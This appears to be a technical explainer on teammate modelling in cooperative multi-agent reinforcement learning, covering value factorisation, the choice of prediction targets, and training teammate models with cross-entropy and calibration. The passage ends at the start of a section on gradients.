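# Teammate modelling in multi-agent reinforcement learning: predicting what other agents will do and using the prediction to communicate and coordinate

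## The setting: teams that learn with partial views

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning extends this to several agents that act in the same environment, such as robots in a warehouse, cars at a junction or units in a computer game. In the cooperative case, the agents form a team in which all receive the same reward and each tries to learn behaviour that increases it.

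An agent in a team must choose its action at the same time as its teammates, usually after seeing only part of the situation, and how good its action is depends on what they do. Teammate modelling is a family of techniques for dealing with this difficulty. Each agent learns a *teammate model*, a function that predicts another team member's action, goal or other behaviour. The agent can use the predictions to judge its own actions, to write messages suited to particular teammates, and to decide whom to message.

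### The formal model

The standard description of a team problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the version that Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, sets out, it has these parts:

- a set of $n$ agents;
- a set of states, where a state $s$ is the full true situation, including whatever no agent can see;
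- a set of actions for each agent, so that one action from every agent makes up a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
- a transition function $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$;
- a single reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, whose value goes to the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, with an observation function that gives the probability of what the agents will see after each joint action;
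- a horizon, which is the number of steps in an episode, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At every step, all the agents choose their actions at the same time. The state then changes, the team receives its reward, and each agent receives its own observation.

Because the state is hidden, an agent usually does better to remember what has happened than to react to its latest observation alone. Its *local history*, $h_i$, is the record of the actions it has taken and the observations it has received so far. A *policy*, $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ after that history. The team's joint policy is the product of the individual ones:

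$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ stands for all the local histories together. The product form expresses the central restriction on the team. Given the histories, each agent makes its choice separately, and none can wait to see what another has picked.

An *action value*, or Q-value, is the estimated future reward of taking a given action in a given situation. The *joint action value* $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ is the estimated future team reward of one combination of everybody's actions. For a team that follows the joint policy $\pi$ after the present step, it satisfies

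$$Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(s, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}') \right],$$

where $\mathbf{h}'$ is the joint history one step later and $\mathbf{a}'$ is the joint action that $\pi$ then selects. The average runs over everything the team does not know, including the true state.

Finding the best joint policy is extremely hard in the worst case. By Amato's count, an agent with two actions and two possible observations has $2^{32}$ deterministic policies over five steps, about 4.3 billion, and a pair of such agents has $2^{64}$ joint policies. The general problem is NEXP-complete, which means that solving it takes roughly doubly exponential effort. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, showed that free communication makes the problem PSPACE-complete, the same class as planning for a single controller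 with an imperfect view. That is still intractable for large problems, but it shows that much of the difficulty comes from agents being unable to share what they observe freely.

### Training together, acting apart

Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can read every agent's observations and often the true state. In *centralised training, decentralised execution* (CTDE), the algorithm learns from every agent's data, but each finished policy runs only on its own agent's data and any messages it receives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks CTDE as the dominant approach to cooperative problems and describes it as a design principle that many algorithms share.

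One large group of CTDE methods relies on *value factorisation*, which builds the joint action value out of per-agent action values. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced the simplest form, VDN, which is a plain sum:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

During training, the algorithm compares this sum with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best actions at the next step. It backpropagates the error, which is the difference between the two, through the sum into every agent's network, so no agent needs a private reward. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value under its own $Q_i$, and together these choices maximise the sum. An individual $Q_i$ does not estimate any particular future reward, because training only fits the sum.

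Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaced the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, which combines the per-agent values in a more flexible way. It has to obey one condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

In words, raising one agent's value must never lower the team's. This is called monotonic mixing, and QMIX enforces it by keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative. The weights can depend on the true state because the mixing network is used only in training, when that state is available. As with VDN, if each agent chooses the action that maximises its own $Q_i$, the team takes the joint action that has the highest value under the mixing network. A later method, QPLEX, can in principle represent every joint action-value function for which the agents' individual best actions together form the best joint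 action.

Rashid and colleagues point out that the monotonic condition prevents QMIX from perfectly representing a value function in which one agent's best action depends on what the others do *at the same time step*. These are the situations in which knowing what its teammates are about to do would help an agent most.

### Why simultaneous action on partial views goes wrong

Agents that act at the same time can fail to coordinate even when nothing is hidden. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies a game in which two agents each choose between two actions and earn 10 if they match and 0 if they do not. Both matching pairs are equally good, so neither agent has a reason to prefer either action, and two agents that choose at random fail half the time.

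Partial views make this worse, because an agent can no longer tell what its teammate is reacting to. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, call partial observability meaningful only when one agent sees something relevant to another agent's choice that the other agent doesn't know and can't infer. This excludes facts that no agent can see, which the team can do nothing about, and facts that every agent can infer without help.

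Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, measured the effect in a simple game. Five agents, drawn at random from a pool of 500, each pulled one of five levers at the same time, knowing only their own identity. The reward grew with the number of different levers pulled. Agents without messages covered 0.59 of the levers on average. Pulling at random would cover about 0.67, so training had not taught them to avoid one another's levers. Agents that could exchange messages before pulling covered 0.94 after reinforcement learning, and 0.99 when they were trained on the right answers directly.

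Partial views also distort learning. Sunehag and colleagues describe spurious rewards, which occur when a teammate's unseen action changes an agent's reward and the agent attributes the change to its own action. Because the teammates are learning too, the relation between an agent's actions and its rewards keeps shifting, a problem known as *nonstationarity*.

### A worked example: lifting a load

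Two agents stand at opposite ends of a load, and each can lift or wait. The team's reward depends on the pair of choices:

| | Teammate lifts | Teammate waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent lifts** | 1 | −0.5 |
| **First agent waits** | 0 | 0 |

If the first agent lifts alone, the load tips and the team is penalised for the damage. If the first agent waits, the team's reward is 0 even when the teammate lifts, because the teammate's end is too heavy to move without help. Suppose the teammate lifts only when it sees the first agent, which happens three times in ten, and the first agent cannot tell when it has been seen.

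With no further information, the first agent can only average over the two cases. Lifting is worth

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-0.5) = -0.05,$$

which is slightly worse than waiting. So the agent waits, and gets 0. It would start lifting only if the teammate's probability of lifting rose above one third.

With a teammate model that always predicts correctly, the agent lifts on the three occasions in ten when the teammate lifts, waits on the others, and earns $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3$ on average. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever action the teammate takes, the agent earns $0.24 \times 1 + 0.14 \times (-0.5) = 0.17$. Accuracy can be misleading, because a model that always predicts "wait" is right 70 per cent of the time, but the agent earns nothing from it because it never changes what the agent does.

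Suppose instead that the first agent can send a message that persuades the teammate always to lift. Both then lift every time, and the team earns 1. Even perfect prediction alone could have earned at most 0.3, because the teammate was going to lift only three times in ten and predicting its choice would not have changed it.

Prediction can also reduce the number of messages an agent needs to send. If each message reduces the reward by 0.1, an agent that always sends one earns 0.9. An agent that predicts perfectly can stay silent when its teammate is going to lift anyway, and earns $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.93$. The gain of 0.03 is small, but it grows with the penalty per message and with the share of messages that would have made no difference.

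In the load example, the first agent should lift if the teammate lifts and wait if the teammate waits. VDN adds separate values for each agent, so a change in the teammate's action shifts the values of lifting and waiting by the same amount and cannot reverse their order. QMIX's monotonic mixing cannot reverse it either. Neither method can therefore reproduce the whole table, though both can still learn that lifting together is best.

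### From counting moves to neural networks

The oldest teammate model comes from fictitious play, which George W. Brown proposed in 1951. Each player counts how often every other player has used each action and treats the relative frequencies as probabilities. If a teammate has lifted on 3 occasions out of 10, the player predicts that it will lift next time with probability 0.3. The player then chooses its best response to those probabilities. In simple games with a shared payoff, players who break ties at random settle on a stable pair of choices, though not always the best pair.

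Claus and Boutilier brought the tally into reinforcement learning. They compared two sorts of learner. An independent learner estimates values for its own actions and ignores the other agents. A joint-action learner estimates a value for every combination of actions, keeps a fictitious-play tally on each teammate, and rates its own action $a_i$ by the average

$$EV(a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} Q(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \Pr(a_j),$$

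where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ is a combination of the other agents' actions and $\Pr(a_j)$ comes from the tally. The same sum gave −0.05 for lifting blindly.

In the matching game, averaged over 100 trials, joint-action learners coordinated only somewhat sooner than independent ones, although they had much more information. Claus and Boutilier explained that the averages a joint-action learner computes are roughly the same as the values an independent learner gets directly from its rewards. After long experience of one habit, an agent also needed a great deal of contrary evidence before its tally reflected a change in its teammate's behaviour. They found further trouble in a harder example, the climbing game, where one agent's departure from a good joint action can bring a heavy penalty. These results suggest that a model that only averages over the past adds little. To earn the 0.3 in the load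 example, an agent has to predict when its teammate will lift, and for that its model needs to take the present situation into account.

Two decades later, Albrecht and Stone (2018) surveyed a field that had become scattered in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*. They define a model broadly, as any function that uses part of what an agent has seen so far to predict something about another agent, such as its next action, its general type of behaviour, or its goals and plans. They sorted the literature into seven main methods, including action frequencies, plan recognition, and recursive reasoning ("I believe that you believe").

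By then deep neural networks had begun to replace the tally. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) had each agent train networks to approximate the other agents' policies by raising the probability assigned to the actions those agents took. These networks needed the other agent's observation as input, so the method used them during training, when that data is available. In *Multi-Agent Incentive Communication via Decentralized Teammate Modeling*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a teammate model during execution. Each agent feeds its local history and a teammate's identity into a network that outputs a *latent vector*, a short list of numbers that summarises the agent's inferences about that teammate. The agent uses this vector to generate a message that directly raises or lowers the teammate's action values.

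### Teammates and opponents

Much of this literature uses the term "opponent modelling" even where no agents are competing. Albrecht and Stone trace this usage to early work on chess and similar games. The methods also apply to teams, but teams differ from competitors in ways that a designer can exploit.

Teammates differ from opponents first in their reward. Pynadath and Tambe define a team only by its members sharing one utility function and having no private goals. An agent that models an opponent looks for weaknesses, and has to allow for a rival that hides its intentions or tries to do it the most harm. A teammate has no motive to mislead, so an agent can assume its messages are honest, and teammates have every reason to follow good advice. Teammates still make mistakes, and an agent with a poor view of the situation may send a message that is honest but wrong.

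Training data is also easier to get for teammates than for opponents. Under CTDE, the algorithm can pool the team's records and check every prediction against what the teammate actually saw and did. Research on opponents often assumes similar access inside a simulator, though a real opponent is unlikely to share its records. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses the opponents' recorded play during training but not afterwards. Teams can also share the network itself. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) describes the common practice of parameter sharing, in which all agents use the same network weights and receive their identity as an extra input.

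Finally, a designer can make the modelled agent easier to predict. When Sunehag and colleagues linked their agents' networks with information channels, the error signal from one agent also adjusted much of the other's network, so that it served both agents. A designer can use the same kind of link to train a teammate to behave in ways its partners can predict well. An opponent would resist such training, because being unpredictable often helps in a contest. The designer must control both agents, so this advantage is lost when an agent has to work with a partner that somebody else trained.

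### The usual test environments

A handful of simulated tasks recur throughout the research:

- **Level-based foraging.** Agents move around a grid and can collect an item of food only if the skill levels of those loading it add up to at least the food's level; Papoudakis and colleagues released a widely used version.
- **Cooperative navigation.** Three agents must spread out to cover three landmarks without colliding, as in the experiments of *Multi-agent Actor-Critic with Time Dynamical Opponent Model* (2022).
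- **Traffic junction.** Cars on set routes choose at each step between gas and brake, to avoid collisions and delay; Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that messages helped more the less each car could see.
- **SMAC.** In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), each agent commands one unit in a StarCraft II battle and sees only what lies near that unit.
- **SMACv2.** Ellis and colleagues randomised the units and starting positions in every episode, because agents could do well in many SMAC battles by repeating a memorised sequence of moves.

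## Choosing what to predict about a teammate

In the load example, the first agent needs to know only whether its teammate is about to lift. Most team tasks last longer than one step, and they give an agent more to predict:

- the teammate's next action;
- the goal or sub-goal behind that action;
- what the teammate observes now;
- the state of the environment some steps later;
- the effect of the teammate's behaviour on the agent's own future reward.

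A network learns to predict any of these from examples paired with the right answer, or label, so the choice of target also determines what data the designer has to record during training.

The best choice of what to predict depends on the task. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* contrasts rock-paper-scissors with chess. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's next move decides the round, and predicting later states adds little because nothing carries over between rounds. In chess, a strong player also has to think about positions many moves later, so a model that predicts only the next move provides only part of what the player needs.

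### The next action

Predicting a teammate's next action requires no extra labelling, because the training record already contains every action the teammate took. The predicted probabilities can also be used directly as the weights in Claus and Boutilier's average over a teammate's possible actions. Recent methods still use this target. In *Dreaming Of Others* (2026), an agent learns a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will unfold. The agent keeps one latent vector for the environment and another for the teammate, and trains the second by predicting the teammate's next action.

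This prediction reaches only one step ahead, which Yu, Jiang and Lu (2024) call short-sighted in *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference*. They give the example of an agent that walks on a grid from (0, 0) to (2, 2). Six different sequences of four moves lead there, so if the agent picks one at random, an observer who knows the destination still has only a one-in-six chance of predicting the sequence. The number of shortest routes grows quickly with distance, reaching 184,756 for a destination ten squares up and ten across.

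### Goals and sub-goals

A goal usually stays the same while the actions that serve it vary, so one correct prediction of it remains useful for several steps. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a race on an 11 × 11 grid, where the opponent heads for one of two points and only the first agent to reach a point collects its reward. After 100,000 training steps, a learner whose action values depended on the opponent's goal had found good routes to both points, while one whose values depended on the opponent's action had good values mostly around one of them. By 10 million steps the gap had largely closed, so in this example knowing the goal mainly made learning faster.

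The training record includes actions but not goals, so designers usually label the goals in hindsight. For each step of a finished episode, Yu and colleagues use the learner's own value estimates to choose one of the next few states as the sub-goal.

If the designer can list the possible goals in advance, an agent can instead keep a probability for each and update it as it watches. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) uses Bayes' rule:

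$$b_{t+1}(g) = \frac{1}{Z}\, b_t(g)\, \Pr(a_t \mid s_t, g),$$

where $b_t(g)$ is the agent's belief at step $t$ that the other agent has goal $g$, $a_t$ is the action the other agent then took, and $Z$ rescales the beliefs so that they add up to 1. Suppose a teammate is equally likely to be heading for food on the left or on the right. It steps left with probability 0.8 if it wants the left item and 0.3 if it wants the right one. After one step left, the belief in the left item rises from 0.5 to 0.73, and after two it reaches 0.88. The method also carries beliefs over from earlier episodes, which gives it a better starting point than an even split.

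Applying the rule requires knowing how an agent with each goal would act. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) uses the agent's own policy for this. Its method, Self Other-Modeling (SOM), estimates the other agent's goal by looking for the goal that would have led the agent itself to act the same way. The policy network takes as input the state, the agent's own goal and its guess at the other agent's goal. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other's position with the two goals swapped, and compares the output with the action the other agent took. It then adjusts only the guessed goal, typically in ten small updates per step, to make that action more probable.

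One of their tests shows that predicting a partner's actions may not reveal its goal. Two agents collected coins of three colours on a grid. Each had a secret colour, and both gained reward for coins of either agent's colour and lost reward for coins of the third. Agents that learned to predict each other's next action were right about half the time, with five actions to choose from. Yet they collected as many coins of the penalised colour as of their partner's colour, so the predictions had not helped them distinguish the two colours. SOM agents, which predicted their partner's goal, collected clearly more coins of their partner's colour and earned more reward.

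Across three games, SOM correctly inferred the other agent's goal in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes. It helped least in a game where one agent had to hold a door open for the other, because an agent could only recognise a role in its partner after learning to play that role itself. The method assumes that the other agent is much like the modeller. This is close to true by design in a team whose members share network weights, but it may not hold for a partner from outside the team.

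Knowing a goal can also help very little. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) studied two agents that competed for food on a grid and could see only nearby squares. They trained a model to map where the opponent was probably heading, using labels made by tracing each episode backwards from where the opponent collected food. On a map with scattered food, in the settings where training was stable, the agent collected 0.31 to 0.64 more items per episode with the model against opponents that simply foraged. An even share of the food was 3.5 items.

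The gain was at most 0.12 against an opponent that tracked the learner and raced it to the nearest food. The learner already knows where it is going, so predicting that the opponent wants the same item adds little information. On a map crowded with food, the gain was at most 0.23 items wherever a learner without the model also trained well, because losing one item matters little when another is close by. Petran and Edelkamp trained only three agents per setting, and some of the smaller gains are within the noise. The reasoning should still apply to teams, where an agent would gain little from predicting the destination of a teammate whose job is to follow it.

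### Present observations and future states

Modelling what a teammate sees now can help an agent predict what the teammate will do next. In the load example, the teammate lifts only when it sees the first agent, so the first agent could predict the teammate's next action if it knew what the teammate saw. The training label is the teammate's recorded observation, which is available during centralised training. Predicting observations adds little when every agent can see everything, so *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) drops observation prediction but keeps action prediction.

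When the prediction target is a future state, the training label comes from a later point in the same recording. In *MAWAM*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a network for teams of robots to generate every robot's next actions together with the images each robot's cameras will record over the next 24 control steps. In simulation, when they removed the training signal for the future images during team training without changing the rest of the network, success fell from 78 to 47 per cent on a task in which one arm holds a lid open while another puts food inside. It fell by six percentage points or less on the four other tasks they tested.

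Success changed little when the network was allowed to finish its predicted images while the robots were acting, which suggests that the benefit came from learning to predict the images during training. The network also plans for the whole team using all the robots' cameras. Predicting the same future is much harder for a single agent with only its own view, partly because the future state depends on every agent's actions, including its own.

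### What the model can take as input

The designer also has to choose the model's inputs. The most informative input is the teammate's local history, or trajectory. SOM requires access to the other agent's actions, and Yu and colleagues assume that the whole history of states and actions is visible. An agent with a partial view often can't observe either. In 2018, Albrecht and Stone still listed reconstructing another agent's policy under partial observability as an open problem.

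Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a model can often manage with the agent's local history alone. Their method, Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), has two networks. An encoder reads the local history $h_i$ and produces a latent vector $z_t$. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the other agents' current observations and actions from that vector. Training minimises

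$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left[\left(\hat{\mathbf{o}}_{-i,t} - \mathbf{o}_{-i,t}\right)^2 - \log \hat{\pi}(\mathbf{a}_{-i,t} \mid z_t)\right],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in the episode. The first term is the squared error between the reconstructed and true observations. The second is small when the decoder gives a high probability to the actions the other agents really took. The other agents' data appears only in the labels, so after training the designer can discard the decoder and keep the encoder. The policy receives $z_t$ alongside the agent's own observation.

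The clearest example is a cooperative game in which two agents must each walk to the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They can send each other messages, but the partner follows one of ten fixed policies, which differ in the messages they use for each colour. In one episode, the LIAM agent was red. It could not tell its colour at first, inferred by step 7 that it was blue, and headed for the wrong landmark. After about ten steps of sending messages and observing its partner's reactions, it corrected its inference and turned towards the red landmark. By that stage, LIAM identified both the agent's colour and the partner's action more than 90 per cent of the time across episodes.

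Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in this game, in level-based foraging and in a predator-prey chase. They compared it with a model that had access to the other agents' true trajectories while acting, and with a policy that had a memory but no explicit model of the other agents. In all three environments, LIAM's rewards were closer to those of the model with full access.

In the colour game, removing either the partner's observation or its action from the reconstruction targets significantly reduced rewards, so each target contributed something the other did not. Rewards fell furthest when the decoder reconstructed only the agent's own data. Predicting which of ten policies the partner was using worked almost as well as LIAM, but fell well behind it when the number of policies rose to 100.

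LIAM works only if the other agent's behaviour leaves some trace in the modeller's observations. Otherwise it can learn no more than an average. In the load example, the first agent cannot tell when its teammate has seen the load, so no model that relies on the agent's local history can improve on predicting that the teammate "lifts three times in ten". The agent would need a message or a more informative history, such as one that shows which way the teammate is facing. A better prediction target would not help, because the history would still lack that information.

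Later methods have kept LIAM's targets and improved the encoder. In *TransAM*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) replaced the recurrent network, which updates one summary step by step, with a transformer that can look back at any recent step directly. They reported more accurate models and higher rewards than earlier methods in tests that included cooperative navigation and a cooking game.

### Learning which target to use

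*Generalized Intention Modeling* adds the last target on the list, the agent's own future reward. The label is the sum of the rewards the agent receives over the next 2 to 10 steps, depending on the environment. This target is the only one of the five that requires no record of what the other agents saw or did. It also lets the model ignore details irrelevant to the reward.

The paper trains this prediction with a contrastive loss, which rewards the network for picking the right answer out of a set of candidates:

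$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp\left(u_t \cdot v(R_t)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}} \exp\left(u_t \cdot v(R_j)/\tau\right)}\right].$$

Here $u_t$ is a vector that the network computes from the agent's local history, $R_t$ is the reward that followed, and $v$ maps that reward to a vector of the same length. The batch $\mathcal{B}$ also contains the rewards that followed at other moments, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. If the network assigns equal probability to 100 candidates, the loss is $\log 100$, or about 4.6, and it approaches 0 as the network learns to identify the true one. Minimising the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the latent vector and the future reward. In a predator-prey test, a plain squared-error loss on the same label did noticeably worse.

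An agent can learn about its teammate by predicting rewards only if those rewards depend on what the teammate does. In the load example, if the first agent always waits, it receives 0 whatever its teammate does. It has to try lifting before its rewards contain any information about the teammate.

Instead of settling on one target, the paper's method, Mixer of Intention eXperts (MIX), trains four separate encoders. They predict the other agents' next actions, their current observations, the future state and the agent's own future reward. All four read only the agent's own observations and actions. A gate then combines their latent vectors $z^1, \dots, z^4$:

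$$e^k = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\left(p^k(z^k)\right), \qquad [w^1, \dots, w^4] = \mathrm{softmax}\left(g([e^1, \dots, e^4])\right), \qquad z^{\mathrm{MIX}} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w^k \odot e^k.$$

The first step brings the four vectors to the same length and scale. In the second, a small network $g$ takes all four as input and outputs weights, and the softmax makes the four weights for each entry positive and sum to 1. The last step multiplies the vectors by these weights entry by entry, so one entry of the result may come mostly from the reward encoder and the next mostly from the observation encoder. Each encoder learns only from its own prediction task. The gate learns from the reward, together with the policy, so it comes to give more weight to whatever helps the agent act.

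*Generalized Intention Modeling* tests MIX in four environments:

- **Kuhn poker**, a two-player game with three cards, in which the opponent's card is hidden;
- **predator-prey**, where the learner is the prey, sees only nearby predators, and gains reward for touching exactly one of them but loses it for touching several;
- **level-based foraging**, here with two agents that compete for the food, in full view of each other;
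- **Google Research Football**, where the learner has to score past six opponents, also in full view.

The paper first gives the same policy one encoder at a time. The ranking of the targets changed from game to game, and every one of them did badly somewhere:

| Environment | Strong single targets | MIX compared with the best single target |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | Opponent's observation, future state | Slightly behind |
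| Predator-prey | Own future reward | Level |
| Level-based foraging | Own future reward | Ahead |
| Google Research Football | Opponent's next action | Ahead |

Predicting the opponent's observation worked well in poker because the observation includes the hidden card. Predicting future reward worked poorly in poker, though it was the best single target in two environments. Predicting the next action generally worked poorly and was highly competitive only in football.

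The paper also compares MIX with three published methods with fixed targets: LIAM; MeLIBA, which predicts actions; and Yu and colleagues' method, which predicts a future state. MIX and LIAM did best in poker. In predator-prey, MIX beat all three, and the future-state method did worse than using no model when the opponents were similar to one another. The paper attributes this poor result to the difficulty of reconstructing the full state from a partial view. In foraging, the future-state method matched MIX unless the opponents were highly varied, when MIX did better. MIX was clearly ahead in football.

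Every method received less reward against opponents not used in training. The results were noisier, but the methods ranked in much the same order, except that the future-state method slightly outperformed MIX in foraging against the least varied opponents. There was no such test in football because the game's built-in players all follow the same program.

Comparisons in foraging support the idea that the gate itself matters. MIX beat a single encoder of equal size trained on all four targets, a version that concatenated the four vectors, and a version that used only one encoder at each step. MIX is moderately slower than LIAM, taking 5.2 milliseconds per decision in predator-prey against 2.7, and 4.3 hours to train against 3.4.

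### From opponents to teammates

Most of the other agents in these tests are opponents. Foraging comes closest to teamwork because some food takes two agents to collect. The approach should carry over easily to teammates, since centralised training already records all the labels the four encoders need. No single target suited every competitive task, so there is no reason to expect one to suit every team task.

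The rankings are less likely to transfer. Members of a team share one reward, so an agent's future reward depends on what all its teammates do and is weak evidence of which teammate affected it. MIX also produces one vector for all the other agents. That may be enough for an agent choosing its own action, but an agent writing a message to one teammate needs a prediction about that teammate. The experiments also kept the other agents' policies fixed while the learner trained, so they don't test the nonstationarity that arises when teammates learn together. The paper leaves to future work teams in which several agents each keep such a model.

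The table below matches each prediction target to the tasks it suits. Much of the evidence comes from small games and from modelling opponents rather than teammates, so the table is better for deciding what to try first than for ruling a target out.

| Target | Suits tasks where | Label | Looks ahead | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Choices must fit together at this very step, as in lifting a load | Recorded action | One step | Many different action sequences serve the same purpose |
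| Goal or sub-goal | Teammates commit to a destination or job for several steps | A known goal, or one worked out in hindsight | Until the goal changes | The teammate's goal is the agent itself, or a wrong guess costs little |
| Current observation | The teammate can see something the agent cannot | Recorded observation | Not at all | Everyone sees everything, or observations are large images |
| Future state | Agents must keep a shared arrangement in place over time | Recorded later state or camera view | A few steps or more | The agent's view is narrow or the scene is complex |
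| Own future reward | It is hard to say in advance which details about the teammate matter | The agent's own rewards | 2 to 10 steps in MIX | Rewards do not yet vary with the teammate's behaviour |
| Learned mixture | The designer does not know which of these applies | All the labels the mixture uses | Varies by target | Computing time is very short |

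## Training the teammate model

Training a model to predict a teammate's next action is ordinary supervised learning, and the team's recorded play supplies both the inputs and the labels.

### From recorded play to a trained model

The procedure has four steps:

1. The agents play with their current policies. The training algorithm stores every agent's observations and actions in a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which it later draws samples.
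2. For every step and every ordered pair of agents, the algorithm matches one agent's local history with the action the other agent took at that step.
3. An encoder and decoder like LIAM's turn the local history and the teammate's identity into a probability for each of the teammate's possible actions. The algorithm adjusts both networks to make the recorded action more probable.
4. When the agents act, they run only the encoder, unless they use the predicted probabilities themselves.

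A team of five has 20 ordered pairs of agents, so a 60-step episode yields 1,200 training examples. When all agents share one set of network weights, as in Yuan and colleagues' method, every example trains the same model.

The input in each training pair should contain only what the agent will have when it makes the prediction. In LIAM, Papoudakis and colleagues train an encoder on the agent's observations up to the present step and its own actions up to the previous step, and the label is the other agent's action at the present step. If the input included the next observation, it would often show where the teammate had just moved. The model would then score well in training but fail in use, because an agent that is about to act has not yet received that observation.

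Some examples are too easy to be worth keeping. In SMAC, a dead unit can only do nothing, so a model whose input shows that the unit has died predicts its later actions perfectly. Leaving those steps out keeps them from inflating the model's accuracy.

### Scoring predictions with cross-entropy

The usual loss for this task is cross-entropy, which *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, applies to every teammate's action:

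$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \hat{p}(a_j \mid h_i, d_j)\right].$$

Here $h_i$ is agent $i$'s local history, $d_j$ is the identity of teammate $j$, $a_j$ is the action that teammate took, and $\hat{p}$ is the probability the model assigned to that action. The average is taken over the recorded examples.

Suppose that in a certain situation a teammate lifts with probability 0.7, waits with probability 0.2 and steps back with probability 0.1. The table shows the loss, calculated with natural logarithms, for three sets of predictions.

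| Predicted probabilities (lift, wait, step back) | Loss if it lifts | Loss if it waits | Loss if it steps back | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.36 | 1.61 | 2.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 1.40 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The models in the top two rows both give lifting the highest probability, so both are right 70 per cent of the time. Yet the overconfident one has a worse average loss than a model that gives every action equal probability. Its loss is 0.34 lower than the other top-row model's each time the teammate lifts, but 3.00 higher each time the teammate waits. This imbalance arises because the logarithmic loss can never fall below zero but grows without limit as the probability given to the true action approaches zero.

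Confident mistakes also produce the largest corrections. The decoder computes a raw score for each action, then converts the scores to probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to an action's score is that action's predicted probability, minus 1 if the teammate took the action. The overconfident model's score for waiting therefore has a slope of −0.99 when the teammate waits, while its score for lifting has a slope of only −0.02 when the teammate lifts.

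A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the predicted actions happen. When it gives lifting a probability of 0.7, the teammate should lift about 70 per cent of the time. A designer can test this by grouping predictions on unseen episodes into probability bands and comparing the average prediction in each band with how often the teammate took the predicted action.

Calibration matters most when an agent uses the probabilities as weights. In the load example, lifting has a positive expected reward only if the teammate lifts with a probability above one third. If the model outputs 0.4 when the true probability is 0.3, the agent expects a reward of 0.10 from lifting but gets −0.05 on average. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that always outputs 0.3 in this example is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the agent decide when to lift. Cross-entropy falls both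 when the probabilities become better calibrated and when they become more specific to the situation.

Large networks can become overconfident by memorising their training examples. One remedy is to soften the labels, for example by using 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 instead of 1, 0 and 0. *Dreaming Of Others* proposes a "calibrated cross-entropy" and includes softened labels as an option, but it reports no experiments. Softening discourages extreme predictions, but it also shifts the best possible answer. If a teammate takes three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the predictions that best fit the softened labels are 0.645, 0.22 and 0.135. A gentler correction is to divide all the raw scores by one constant, fitted on unseen episodes, which changes the model's confidence without changing its ranking of the actions.

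Exploration adds noise to the labels, because agents in training take some actions at random. In the experiments of *ROMA* (2020), a method in which agents learn roles, the share of random choices starts at 100 per cent, when there is nothing to predict, and falls to 5 per cent over the first 50,000 steps. Even at 5 per cent, with three actions, an exact copy of the teammate's policy would have an average loss of 0.17. Value-based methods can instead use the teammate's highest-valued action as the label. That label suits a model used after training, when exploration has stopped.

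### Which gradients to let through

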